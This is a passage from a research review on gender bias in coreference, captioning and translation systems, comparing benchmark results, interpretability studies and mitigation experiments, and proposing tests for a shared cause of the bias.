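| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | – |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | – |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

The first three are dedicated translation systems. TowerBase is Llama 2 further trained on multilingual text and translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase further trained on instructions for translation tasks.

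These numbers allow a rough estimate of how often the pronoun made no difference. Llama 2 was right on 64.8 percent of pro-stereotypical sentences and 40.1 percent of anti-stereotypical ones. Subtracting the pairs where it got both right,

64.8 + 40.1 − 2 × 13.1 = 78.7,

so in nearly four fifths of the pairs it got exactly one version right. Apart from cases where the method could read no gender in the other version, Llama 2 had written the same noun for "he" and "she". For TowerInstruct the figure is about 52 percent.

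All three dedicated systems correctly translated both a male and a female librarian, but none produced "la meccanica" for a female mechanic. Between 62 and 82 percent of the pairs they got right involved jobs stereotyped as female, so they followed "he" against a feminine stereotype much more readily than "she" against a masculine one. A tendency to default to male forms, in addition to the stereotypes, would produce this asymmetry. TowerInstruct's correct pairs were split almost evenly between the two kinds of job, but its better results on women came with a drop of almost 8 points on men compared with Llama 2.

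Minimal pair accuracy has the same flaw that Saunders and colleagues found in WinoMT. A system that gave both people the pronoun's gender would score 100 percent, so the measure can detect that a pronoun has an effect, but not whether it affects only the right noun.

Manna and colleagues also examined the systems' attention weights, which measure how much information from each word goes into the representation of another. The weights for a word add up to 1, so in a sentence of 13 words, about the average here, evenly spread attention would give each word 0.08. In the language models, two attention heads in the fifteenth layer stood out. They gave a feminine pronoun a weight of between 0.11 and 0.19 when the model wrote the noun for the person it referred to, and at most 0.04 when the model wrote the other person's noun. At least in the pairs that the models translated correctly, information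 from the pronoun seems to go to the noun it belongs to.

More attention to the pronoun did not guarantee a better translation. One of the two heads gave the pronoun a weight of 0.11 in Llama 2 and 0.17 in TowerBase, yet TowerBase was no better at using the pronoun. The large improvement came only with TowerInstruct, where the weight rose slightly, to 0.19. The models also gave more attention to "she" than to "he", which the researchers take as a sign that a feminine pronoun has to overcome a masculine default. They caution that attention weights are correlational. The clearest test would be to change the weights and see whether the noun changes.

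### Language models as translators

The first language models used for translation did much worse than dedicated systems on this test. *The power of Prompts* (2024) reports results on the pro-stereotypical half of WinoMT, where the stereotype gives the right answer. In Spanish, Google Translate was right 89.8 percent of the time and Llama 2 7B 73.1 percent. Llama's F1 was 78.5 for men and 66.4 for women, so its bias toward masculine forms made its results worse for women even in jobs that women mostly do.

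Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, ran WinoMT on eight newer language models in seven languages. The table gives the stereotype gaps of six of them, here measured in accuracy:

| Into | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.4 | 27.2 | 38.7 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 57.3 |
| French | 23.3 | 22.7 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 28.3 | 47.2 |
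| German | 19.6 | 22.4 | 32.7 | 21.0 | 29.6 | 50.0 |
| Italian | 23.7 | 26.5 | 31.7 | 15.5 | 27.3 | 46.8 |
| Russian | 22.5 | 27.2 | 37.3 | 12.1 | 29.4 | 52.1 |
| Spanish | 22.0 | 24.1 | 28.3 | 12.1 | 27.3 | 39.1 |
| Ukrainian | 23.2 | 23.2 | 34.8 | 13.0 | 29.0 | 55.1 |

The reasoning model o4-mini has the smallest gap in six of the seven languages. Reasoning through a sentence before translating it may help a model work out who "she" refers to, though a single model is weak evidence for that.

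The Italian row can be compared with the dedicated systems because Manna and colleagues measured accuracy on the same two halves of WinoMT. The gap was 22.6 points for mBART and 27.6 for NLLB-200, about the same as for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1. The newer models may still make far fewer errors. Systems with very different accuracies can have the same gap, and Mekky and colleagues do not report the accuracies.

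The 8B Llama model had a larger gap than the 1B and 3B versions in every language, but this doesn't prove that larger Llama models are worse. The smaller models may have had smaller gaps only because they had a stronger male default.

Xu and Mendes (2026), in *Gender Bias Evaluation in English-Portuguese Automated Translation Outputs*, avoided the problems of automatic reading by marking translations by hand. They used only 120 sentences, all anti-stereotypical, half about men and half about women. The results in percent were:

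| | Google Translate | DeepL | ChatGPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job title, gender given: correct | 67.5 | 58.3 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| Job title, gender given: made masculine | 67.5 | 70.8 | 46.7 | 75.0 |
| Job title, gender not given: follows stereotype | 88.3 | 82.5 | 75.8 | 72.5 |
| Pronoun: correct gender | 54.2 | 54.2 | 71.7 | 96.7 |
| Pronoun: gender no longer visible | 41.7 | 42.5 | 25.8 | 3.3 |

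The two language models did worse than the two dedicated translators on job titles whose gender the sentence gives. The first two rows imply that DeepSeek was right about 46 of the 60 men and only 16 of the 60 women, so it defaulted strongly to the male form as well as following the stereotype. ChatGPT was right about 31 men and 35 women, so its errors followed the stereotype in both directions. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* reported better results for GPT-4o-mini, which beat the traditional systems when the source was German. This may be because a German noun usually shows the gender that an English one leaves to the pronoun.

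DeepSeek translated almost every pronoun correctly but almost half the job titles wrongly. It could translate "she" as "ela" without connecting it to the noun, as Google Translate had done with the baker. A correct pronoun combined with a wrong job title can change what a sentence means. Xu and Mendes include "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because she won the lottery", where "she" is meant to be the mechanic. If the translation makes the mechanic male and the clerk female but keeps "ela", a Portuguese reader will conclude that the clerk won.

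The dedicated translators often avoided this because Portuguese can drop the subject of a verb and has possessives that don't show the owner's gender. Their pronoun scores are lower mostly because information is missing, not because it is wrong. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) examined the effect on comprehension more directly, using short English texts in which pronouns help show whether there is one person or two. After translation into Arabic, Russian or Romanian, high quality scores did not correspond to accurate counts of the people.

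### A picture in place of the pronoun

If the source has no gendered pronoun, better coreference cannot help, but a picture might. *Vision Matters When It Should* (2021) tested translation systems that take an image as well as text. A Turkish caption often leaves out a gender that its English translation needs. The study built Turkish-English pairs from captioned photographs and found that systems relied on the picture more when the text was ambiguous in this way. Earlier systems had seemed to gain little from pictures on ordinary translation data, where the text is usually enough.

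The paper concludes that images could help with gender, because a system that can see the person depends less on which words usually occur together. It also warns that its own photographs and captions may be gender-biased. A translation system that takes gender from a picture is doing the same task as a captioning program, and could likewise mistake a woman on a snowboard for a man. If the picture showed two people, the system would also have to work out which of them the sentence is about. In the VisoGender test, several vision-language models did much worse at that than at describing one person alone.

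## Experiments that test for a common cause

Coreference, captioning and translation systems make similar mistakes about gender, but the causes can differ. A captioning program might call a woman on a motorcycle a man because its training data included few women on motorcycles, while a translation system might use the masculine form for a female mechanic because it failed to connect "she" with "mechanic". To test for a common cause, researchers have to change the suspected cause and see which mistakes change with it.

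### Five possible causes

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| The training data contains too few women | Errors lean toward "he" in every job and setting, and shrink when men and women appear equally often |
| People mention gender selectively, or assume it | Programs repeat the guesses in their training data, and removing those guesses reduces the errors |
| Contextual cues are easier to learn than the person | Errors grow when the person is harder to make out than the cue |
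| The program has to give one answer | Its answers are more lopsided than its probabilities, and errors fall when it can stay neutral |
| Systems share a component, such as word vectors or a pretrained model | Systems built on the same component have similar biases, and correcting the component corrects them all |

Several of these causes could operate at once. Unlike the other four, a shared component can only pass on a bias that came from somewhere else.

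Experiments on training data give mixed evidence that a shortage of women in the data causes the bias. OntoNotes has far more men than women, and adding gender-swapped copies of its documents nearly closed the WinoBias gap. But training a captioning model on equal numbers of men and women barely reduced its errors. However, adding a swapped copy of a document balances the genders within every job and situation it mentions, while resampling pictures balances only the totals.

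The evidence about people's habits is weaker. COCO's annotators sometimes wrote "man" when the image didn't show the person's gender. This shows how guesses enter the data, but not how many of a program's errors they cause. To measure that, researchers could train the same program twice, once with the guesses and once without.

Jia and colleagues measured how much a model amplified gender bias in activity recognition. About two thirds of the amplification came from requiring the model to give a single answer, so the rest must have another cause.

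### Pronouns in ELMo's training text

In *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019) traced gender bias from a body of text into a shared component, ELMo, and from there into a coreference system. ELMo is a pretrained model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector. Older methods such as GloVe give "doctor" the same vector everywhere, but ELMo's vector for "doctor" depends on the rest of the sentence, so it can change when "his" becomes "her".

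The researchers counted the pronouns in ELMo's training text and how often they appeared together with the WinoBias occupations:

| | Male pronouns | Female pronouns | Female share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 5,300,000 | 1,600,000 | 23% |
| With mostly male jobs | 170,000 | 33,000 | 16% |
| With mostly female jobs | 81,000 | 36,000 | 31% |

Male pronouns outnumber female ones even alongside jobs held mostly by women, so a program that went by these totals would default to "he" for both mostly male and mostly female jobs. But the female share is almost twice as high alongside mostly female jobs as alongside mostly male ones. A program that learned this difference could also follow stereotypes, so both errors could come from the same text.

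These totals combine 20 jobs in each group, so "she" may still be more common than "he" with some of them, such as nurse. Also, a pronoun that appears with a job title doesn't always refer to the worker.

### From ELMo to a coreference system

Zhao and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict a person's gender from ELMo's vector for the job title alone. In "the engineer went back to her home", for example, the classifier received only the vector for "engineer". The sentences came from OntoNotes, and the researchers added a gender-swapped copy of each so that there were as many women as men.

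The classifier correctly identified 95.1 percent of the men and 80.6 percent of the women. The paper describes this as 14 percent more accurate for men, meaning percentage points. The test was small, with 62 sentences and their swapped copies, so these figures correspond to about 59 of 62 men and 50 of 62 women. The classifier had trained on equal numbers of men and women, so its lean toward men probably came from the vectors. The vector for "engineer" seems to reflect "her" less strongly than "his". A translator that used such vectors would have less evidence for a feminine noun than for a masculine one.

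The researchers also tested a coreference system that used ELMo along with GloVe. They tried two remedies. One was to retrain the system on gender-swapped documents. The other required no retraining: they ran ELMo on each test sentence and on a gender-swapped copy, then gave the system the average of the two sets of vectors. These are the results on the WinoBias development sentences:

| Coreference system | Type 1 gap | Type 2 gap | F1 on OntoNotes |
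|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe only | 26.6 | 13.5 | 67.7 |
| GloVe and ELMo | 29.6 | 7.1 | 72.7 |
| GloVe and ELMo, both neutralized | 11.1 | 1.1 | 71.1 |
| GloVe and ELMo, retrained on swapped documents | 1.0 | 1.2 | 71.0 |

The paper's introduction says the disparity is nearly 30 percent higher in the ELMo system than in a similar GloVe system. But in the paper's table, 29.6 points is the ELMo system's entire gap, only 3 points more than the GloVe system's. In Type 2 sentences, where grammar determines the answer, the gap nearly halved with ELMo. The two systems also differed in design, so ELMo may not have caused either change.

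Neutralizing the ELMo vectors removed well over half of the Type 1 gap, so the system was using gender information from them. Retraining on swapped documents removed nearly all of the gap without neutralizing the vectors. A biased component can therefore contribute to a biased system, but the system's later training seems to determine how much it relies on that bias.

### Whether biased vectors predict biased applications

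If shared vectors were the main cause, making them more biased should make every application built on them more biased. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with hundreds of trained models. They measured the vectors with a standard test called WEAT. One version starts by calculating, for each male or female word *w*,

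s(w) = average closeness to career words − average closeness to family words,

where closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It then compares the scores of the male words with those of the female words. The result is high if words like "brother" lie nearer to career words and words like "sister" nearer to family words.

The researchers raised and lowered this bias in two ways. They either removed selected sentences, less than 5 percent of the text, before training the vectors, or moved the vectors after training, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. They then trained an application on each set of vectors and measured the application's bias.

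In coreference resolution, the WinoBias gap had a moderate positive correlation with the bias of the vectors when these were produced with word2vec, but no correlation when they were produced with fastText, another common method. The researchers suggest that fastText showed no correlation because it builds a word's vector from overlapping fragments of its spelling, so changing one word affects many others. In hate speech detection, in English and Spanish, they found no reliable relation, and in some conditions more biased vectors went with less biased applications.

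The choice of words may explain part of this. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) matched the words used to measure the vectors to those in the application's test, and found that WEAT could then roughly predict bias in coreference resolution. That makes sense if a coreference system learns particular associations, such as one between "carpenter" and "he", which a score based on general career and family words could easily miss. Neither study tested captioning or translation.

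### Correcting a pretrained model

Developers often fine-tune a pretrained model, which means training it further for one task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested whether removing bias before fine-tuning also removes it from the fine-tuned model. They used RoBERTa to detect toxic comments and to name a person's occupation from an online biography. The biographies covered 28 occupations, and the researchers had deleted the pronouns.

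Correcting RoBERTa's bias before fine-tuning made almost no difference to its bias in identifying occupations from biographies. The fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". Even a version with no pretraining had almost the same pattern of bias across occupations (correlation 0.93). The fine-tuning data explained the pattern better. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10 percent higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5 percent higher.

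Balancing the number of men and women in the biographies had little effect on the pretrained model's bias, much as resampling had little effect in captioning. Steed and colleagues point out that counts are only a proxy for bias in the data, because resampling leaves the wording of each biography unchanged. Changing the associations in the task data sometimes reduced bias in models without pretraining, so pretraining also seems to play a part.

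Neither task is one of the three compared here. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), which includes coreference resolution among its four tasks, describes training a model on one task while reducing its bias, then replacing the final layer and fine-tuning the model on another task without further correction. Its result is more hopeful, as some of the reduction can carry over. The results may differ because Steed and colleagues adjusted the model's word representations and did not train it on a task designed to reduce bias.

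Fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but prompting leaves its parameters unchanged. *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt Adapted Language Models* reports that bias in pretrained models such as Mistral carries over when people adapt them by prompting. A shared component is therefore a more plausible common cause in current language models, which can resolve pronouns and translate with the same parameters, than in the separately trained systems of 2018.

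### When the cue is easier than the answer

Hall and colleagues tested the third possible cause, cues that are easier to learn than the person, on standard collections of small images. They randomly divided the image categories into two classes, which a program had to tell apart, and inverted some of the images, as in a photographic negative. Inversion has nothing to do with what an image shows, but the researchers could make it as useful a clue to the class as they wanted. Inversion corresponds to a snowboard in a captioning test, and the class corresponds to the person's gender.

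The researchers inverted a share ½ − ε of the pictures in one class and ½ + ε in the other. At ε = 0, half of each class is inverted, so inversion gives no clue to a picture's class. At ε = 0.3, 20 percent of one class and 80 percent of the other are inverted. At ε = 0.5, all the inverted pictures are in the second class, so inversion fully reveals the class. Programs did not amplify the association at ε = 0, when there was none to learn, or at ε = 0.5, when it could not get any stronger. At values in between, they consistently amplified it, generally by more as the association in the data grew stronger.

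The researchers then followed one kind of program through training. It soon classified pictures correctly when inversion pointed to the right class, but it got most of the others wrong. Amplification was strongest at this stage and fell as the program learned to recognize the pictures' contents. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the program had to detect inversion and could use the contents as a clue, it underused the association at first.

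The most direct test used images made by blending two pictures. One picture determined the class, and the other served as a clue to it. When the clue was faint, the programs' predictions showed a weaker association between clue and class than the data did. The programs amplified the association only once the clue was more visible than the picture that determined the class, and the amplification grew as the clue became clearer.

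This explanation fits several results from real tasks. Learners' errors made sentences harder to understand but left the job titles intact, and the stereotype gap widened. A similar problem arises in captioning when the person in a picture is small and the motorcycle is large. But the explanation covers only errors in the direction of the cue, so it can't account for captions of kitchen pictures that mentioned too few women, since the kitchen should have suggested a woman.

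In these experiments, amplification was high in very small programs, fell as they grew and then rose again. Hall and colleagues suggest that small programs can learn only the easy clue, while large ones can learn both kinds of clue and use the easy one to become more confident. Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification.

### Why equal numbers may not be enough

Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, give a mathematical account of a related problem. By "bias" they mean a difference in error between two groups, so their theory concerns gender gaps like the one in captioning, not output that is more lopsided than the training data. They compare training one model for both groups with training a separate model for each:

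amplification = difference in error with one shared model / difference in error with separate models.

A value above 1 means that sharing a model made the groups more unequal.

Their main result is a formula for each group's expected error in a simple model that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The formula accounts for the groups' sizes, how much their features vary, how many errors their labels contain and how large the model is. It predicts that a shared model can increase inequality even when the groups are equally large and the data contains no misleading cue.

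A made-up example with a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose the right answer is 1 times the feature in group A and 4 times the feature in group B. The groups are equally large, but the feature varies more in A, where its average square is 2, than in B, where it is 1. Separate models with enough data would learn both rules and make no errors. A shared model has to use one weight, w, for everyone, which gives an average squared error of

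2(w − 1)² in group A and (w − 4)² in group B.

The total is smallest when w is 2, which gives an error of 2 in group A and 4 in group B. Separate models would have had equal error on both groups. The compromise favors A because its feature values are larger, so the same deviation in w adds more to the total there.

Something similar could happen in captioning if the visible evidence of gender worked differently for men and women. Equal numbers of pictures of each would then not produce equal error rates. This could be another reason resampling helped so little, but none of the captioning studies measured whether the evidence differs.

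Sharing a model between groups can also narrow the gap in their error rates. Subramonian and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits colored red or green, with wrong labels on 5 percent of the red digits and 25 percent of the green ones. Separate networks for each color had very different error rates. A shared network had similar error rates for both colors, because it could apply what it learned from the cleaner red examples to the green ones.

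In the calculations, models with more parameters than training examples generally amplified the difference, and those with fewer generally reduced it. The theory assumes features that follow a bell curve and a model far simpler than a captioning program, so it shows that these effects are possible but doesn't prove that they occur in captioning programs.

### Looking for the bias inside a model

If the tasks share a cause, one might expect to find the bias in similar places inside the models. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, examined GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", it gave "she" a probability of 22.4 percent and "he" 3.1 percent. The model thus favored "she" before it had to choose a word, so being forced to give one answer cannot be the whole cause. The researchers measured this preference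 as

y = probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype / probability of the pronoun that follows it,

which is 3.1 / 22.4, or 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised y to 13.1.

To find out which parts of the model carried the effect, they kept "nurse" in the sentence but gave selected neurons the values those neurons had when "man" replaced "nurse". If y rose, those neurons were passing on information about gender. The strongest effects came from the model's initial word vectors and its first layer. Much of the association with women therefore seems to be in the model's representation of the word "nurse", as it is in older word vectors.

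They found a different pattern with WinoBias sentences cut off after the pronoun, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They compared the probabilities of "was caring", which would make "she" the nurse, and "was screaming", which would make her the farmer. Then they changed "she" to "he" and tested the attention heads. In a small version of GPT-2, ten of the 144 heads were enough to match the effect of all of them, and the most important heads were in the middle layers. Earlier work had already linked one of these heads to coreference resolution, so switching it off to reduce bias might also impair that ability.

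The effect on WinoBias sentences mostly grew with model size, from 0.25 in the small version of GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. The stereotype gap in the Qwen models shrank with size, but those models were given complete sentences, while GPT-2 was given nothing after the pronoun that could show who it referred to. Larger models may rely more on stereotypes when they have no other evidence and also use evidence better when they have it.

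*What Changed?* (2022) repeated the analysis on versions of GPT-2 given further training, some of it to reduce bias. The effects of individual neurons were again concentrated in the first two layers, but the most important attention heads differed between versions.

Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Images Speak Louder than Words*, used the same general method on GLIP, a model that finds objects in a picture from a list of names. For each object, they measured how much more often GLIP wrongly reported it in pictures of one gender than the other, then added up these differences to get a bias score. The score on COCO was 1.434. Hiding the people in the pictures lowered it by 32.6 percent, while replacing "man" and "woman" with "person" in the text lowered it by 15.5 percent.

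They conclude that the image side of the model contributes more to the bias, but acknowledge that the text was only a list of names, which may have limited its contribution. Part of the score would arise by chance, since randomly splitting the pictures of men in half gave a score of 0.278.

In the 2026 vision-language study by Zhao and colleagues (not the ELMo researchers), the late language layers had the greatest effect in LLaVA-1.5. Which layers had the most effect also depended on the question. In InstructBLIP, another vision-language model, the layers that process the picture had almost no effect when the question named an occupation, but the largest effect when it did not. The researchers also warn that weakening LLaVA-1.5's picture layers may have reduced bias only by damaging the model's vision, which would make it answer "no" more often.

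| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Where the effect was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | A job title | Probabilities of "he" and "she" | Word vectors and first layer |
| Vig and colleagues | GPT-2 | A pronoun | Probabilities of two endings | Middle attention heads |
| Weng and colleagues | GLIP | The person's image or gender words | Objects wrongly reported | Image side |
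| Zhao and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 | The gender word in a question | Probability of "yes" | Last language layer |

These studies locate the bias in different places, but they also measure different things. GLIP makes errors about objects, with the person's gender as the cue, whereas a captioning program that calls a woman on a motorcycle a man makes an error about gender, with the object as the cue. Even within the GPT-2 family, changing a job title and changing a pronoun gave different locations. The differences are therefore weak evidence against a common cause, just as a match would have been weak evidence for one.

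### One model and three tasks

A better experiment would use a single vision-language model to resolve pronouns, caption pictures and translate. Researchers would change one possible cause of gender bias for only a few occupations and measure the effect on all three tasks.

For example, they could repeat part of the model's text training with the pronouns near "carpenter" and "mechanic" reversed, as Nadkarni and colleagues did with other occupations, and leave those near "plumber" and "electrician" unchanged. If associations in text are a shared cause, the model should make fewer mistakes about female carpenters in all three tasks, while its mistakes about female plumbers should stay about as frequent. If only coreference and translation improved, the mistakes in captioning would have to come from something else. They could test whether the training captions are the source by training a second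 copy of the model, changing only the picture captions in its training data.

The test would need separate items with no evidence of gender, to measure the male default. Otherwise, a change that made the model say "she" more often would appear to reduce stereotyping, because it would reduce errors about female carpenters. Letting the model answer "person", or give both the masculine and feminine forms in Spanish, would show how much of the bias comes from having to choose a gender.

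Comparing one model's scores on the three tasks, without changing anything, would not show whether the biases share a cause. A model might have trouble with the same occupations in each task because it uses one association everywhere, or because it learned similar associations separately from text and from pictures. Different scores would not rule out a shared cause either, since some tasks provide clearer evidence than others. Xiang and colleagues found that MiniCPM-o 2.6 had almost no gender gap in captions but a strong male default when it had to choose "his" or "her".

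None of these studies changes one model and then measures all three tasks. Nadkarni and colleagues used WinoBias, and Weng and colleagues used only object detection. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* comes closest in design because it follows a correction from one task to another, but of the three tasks it includes only coreference resolution.
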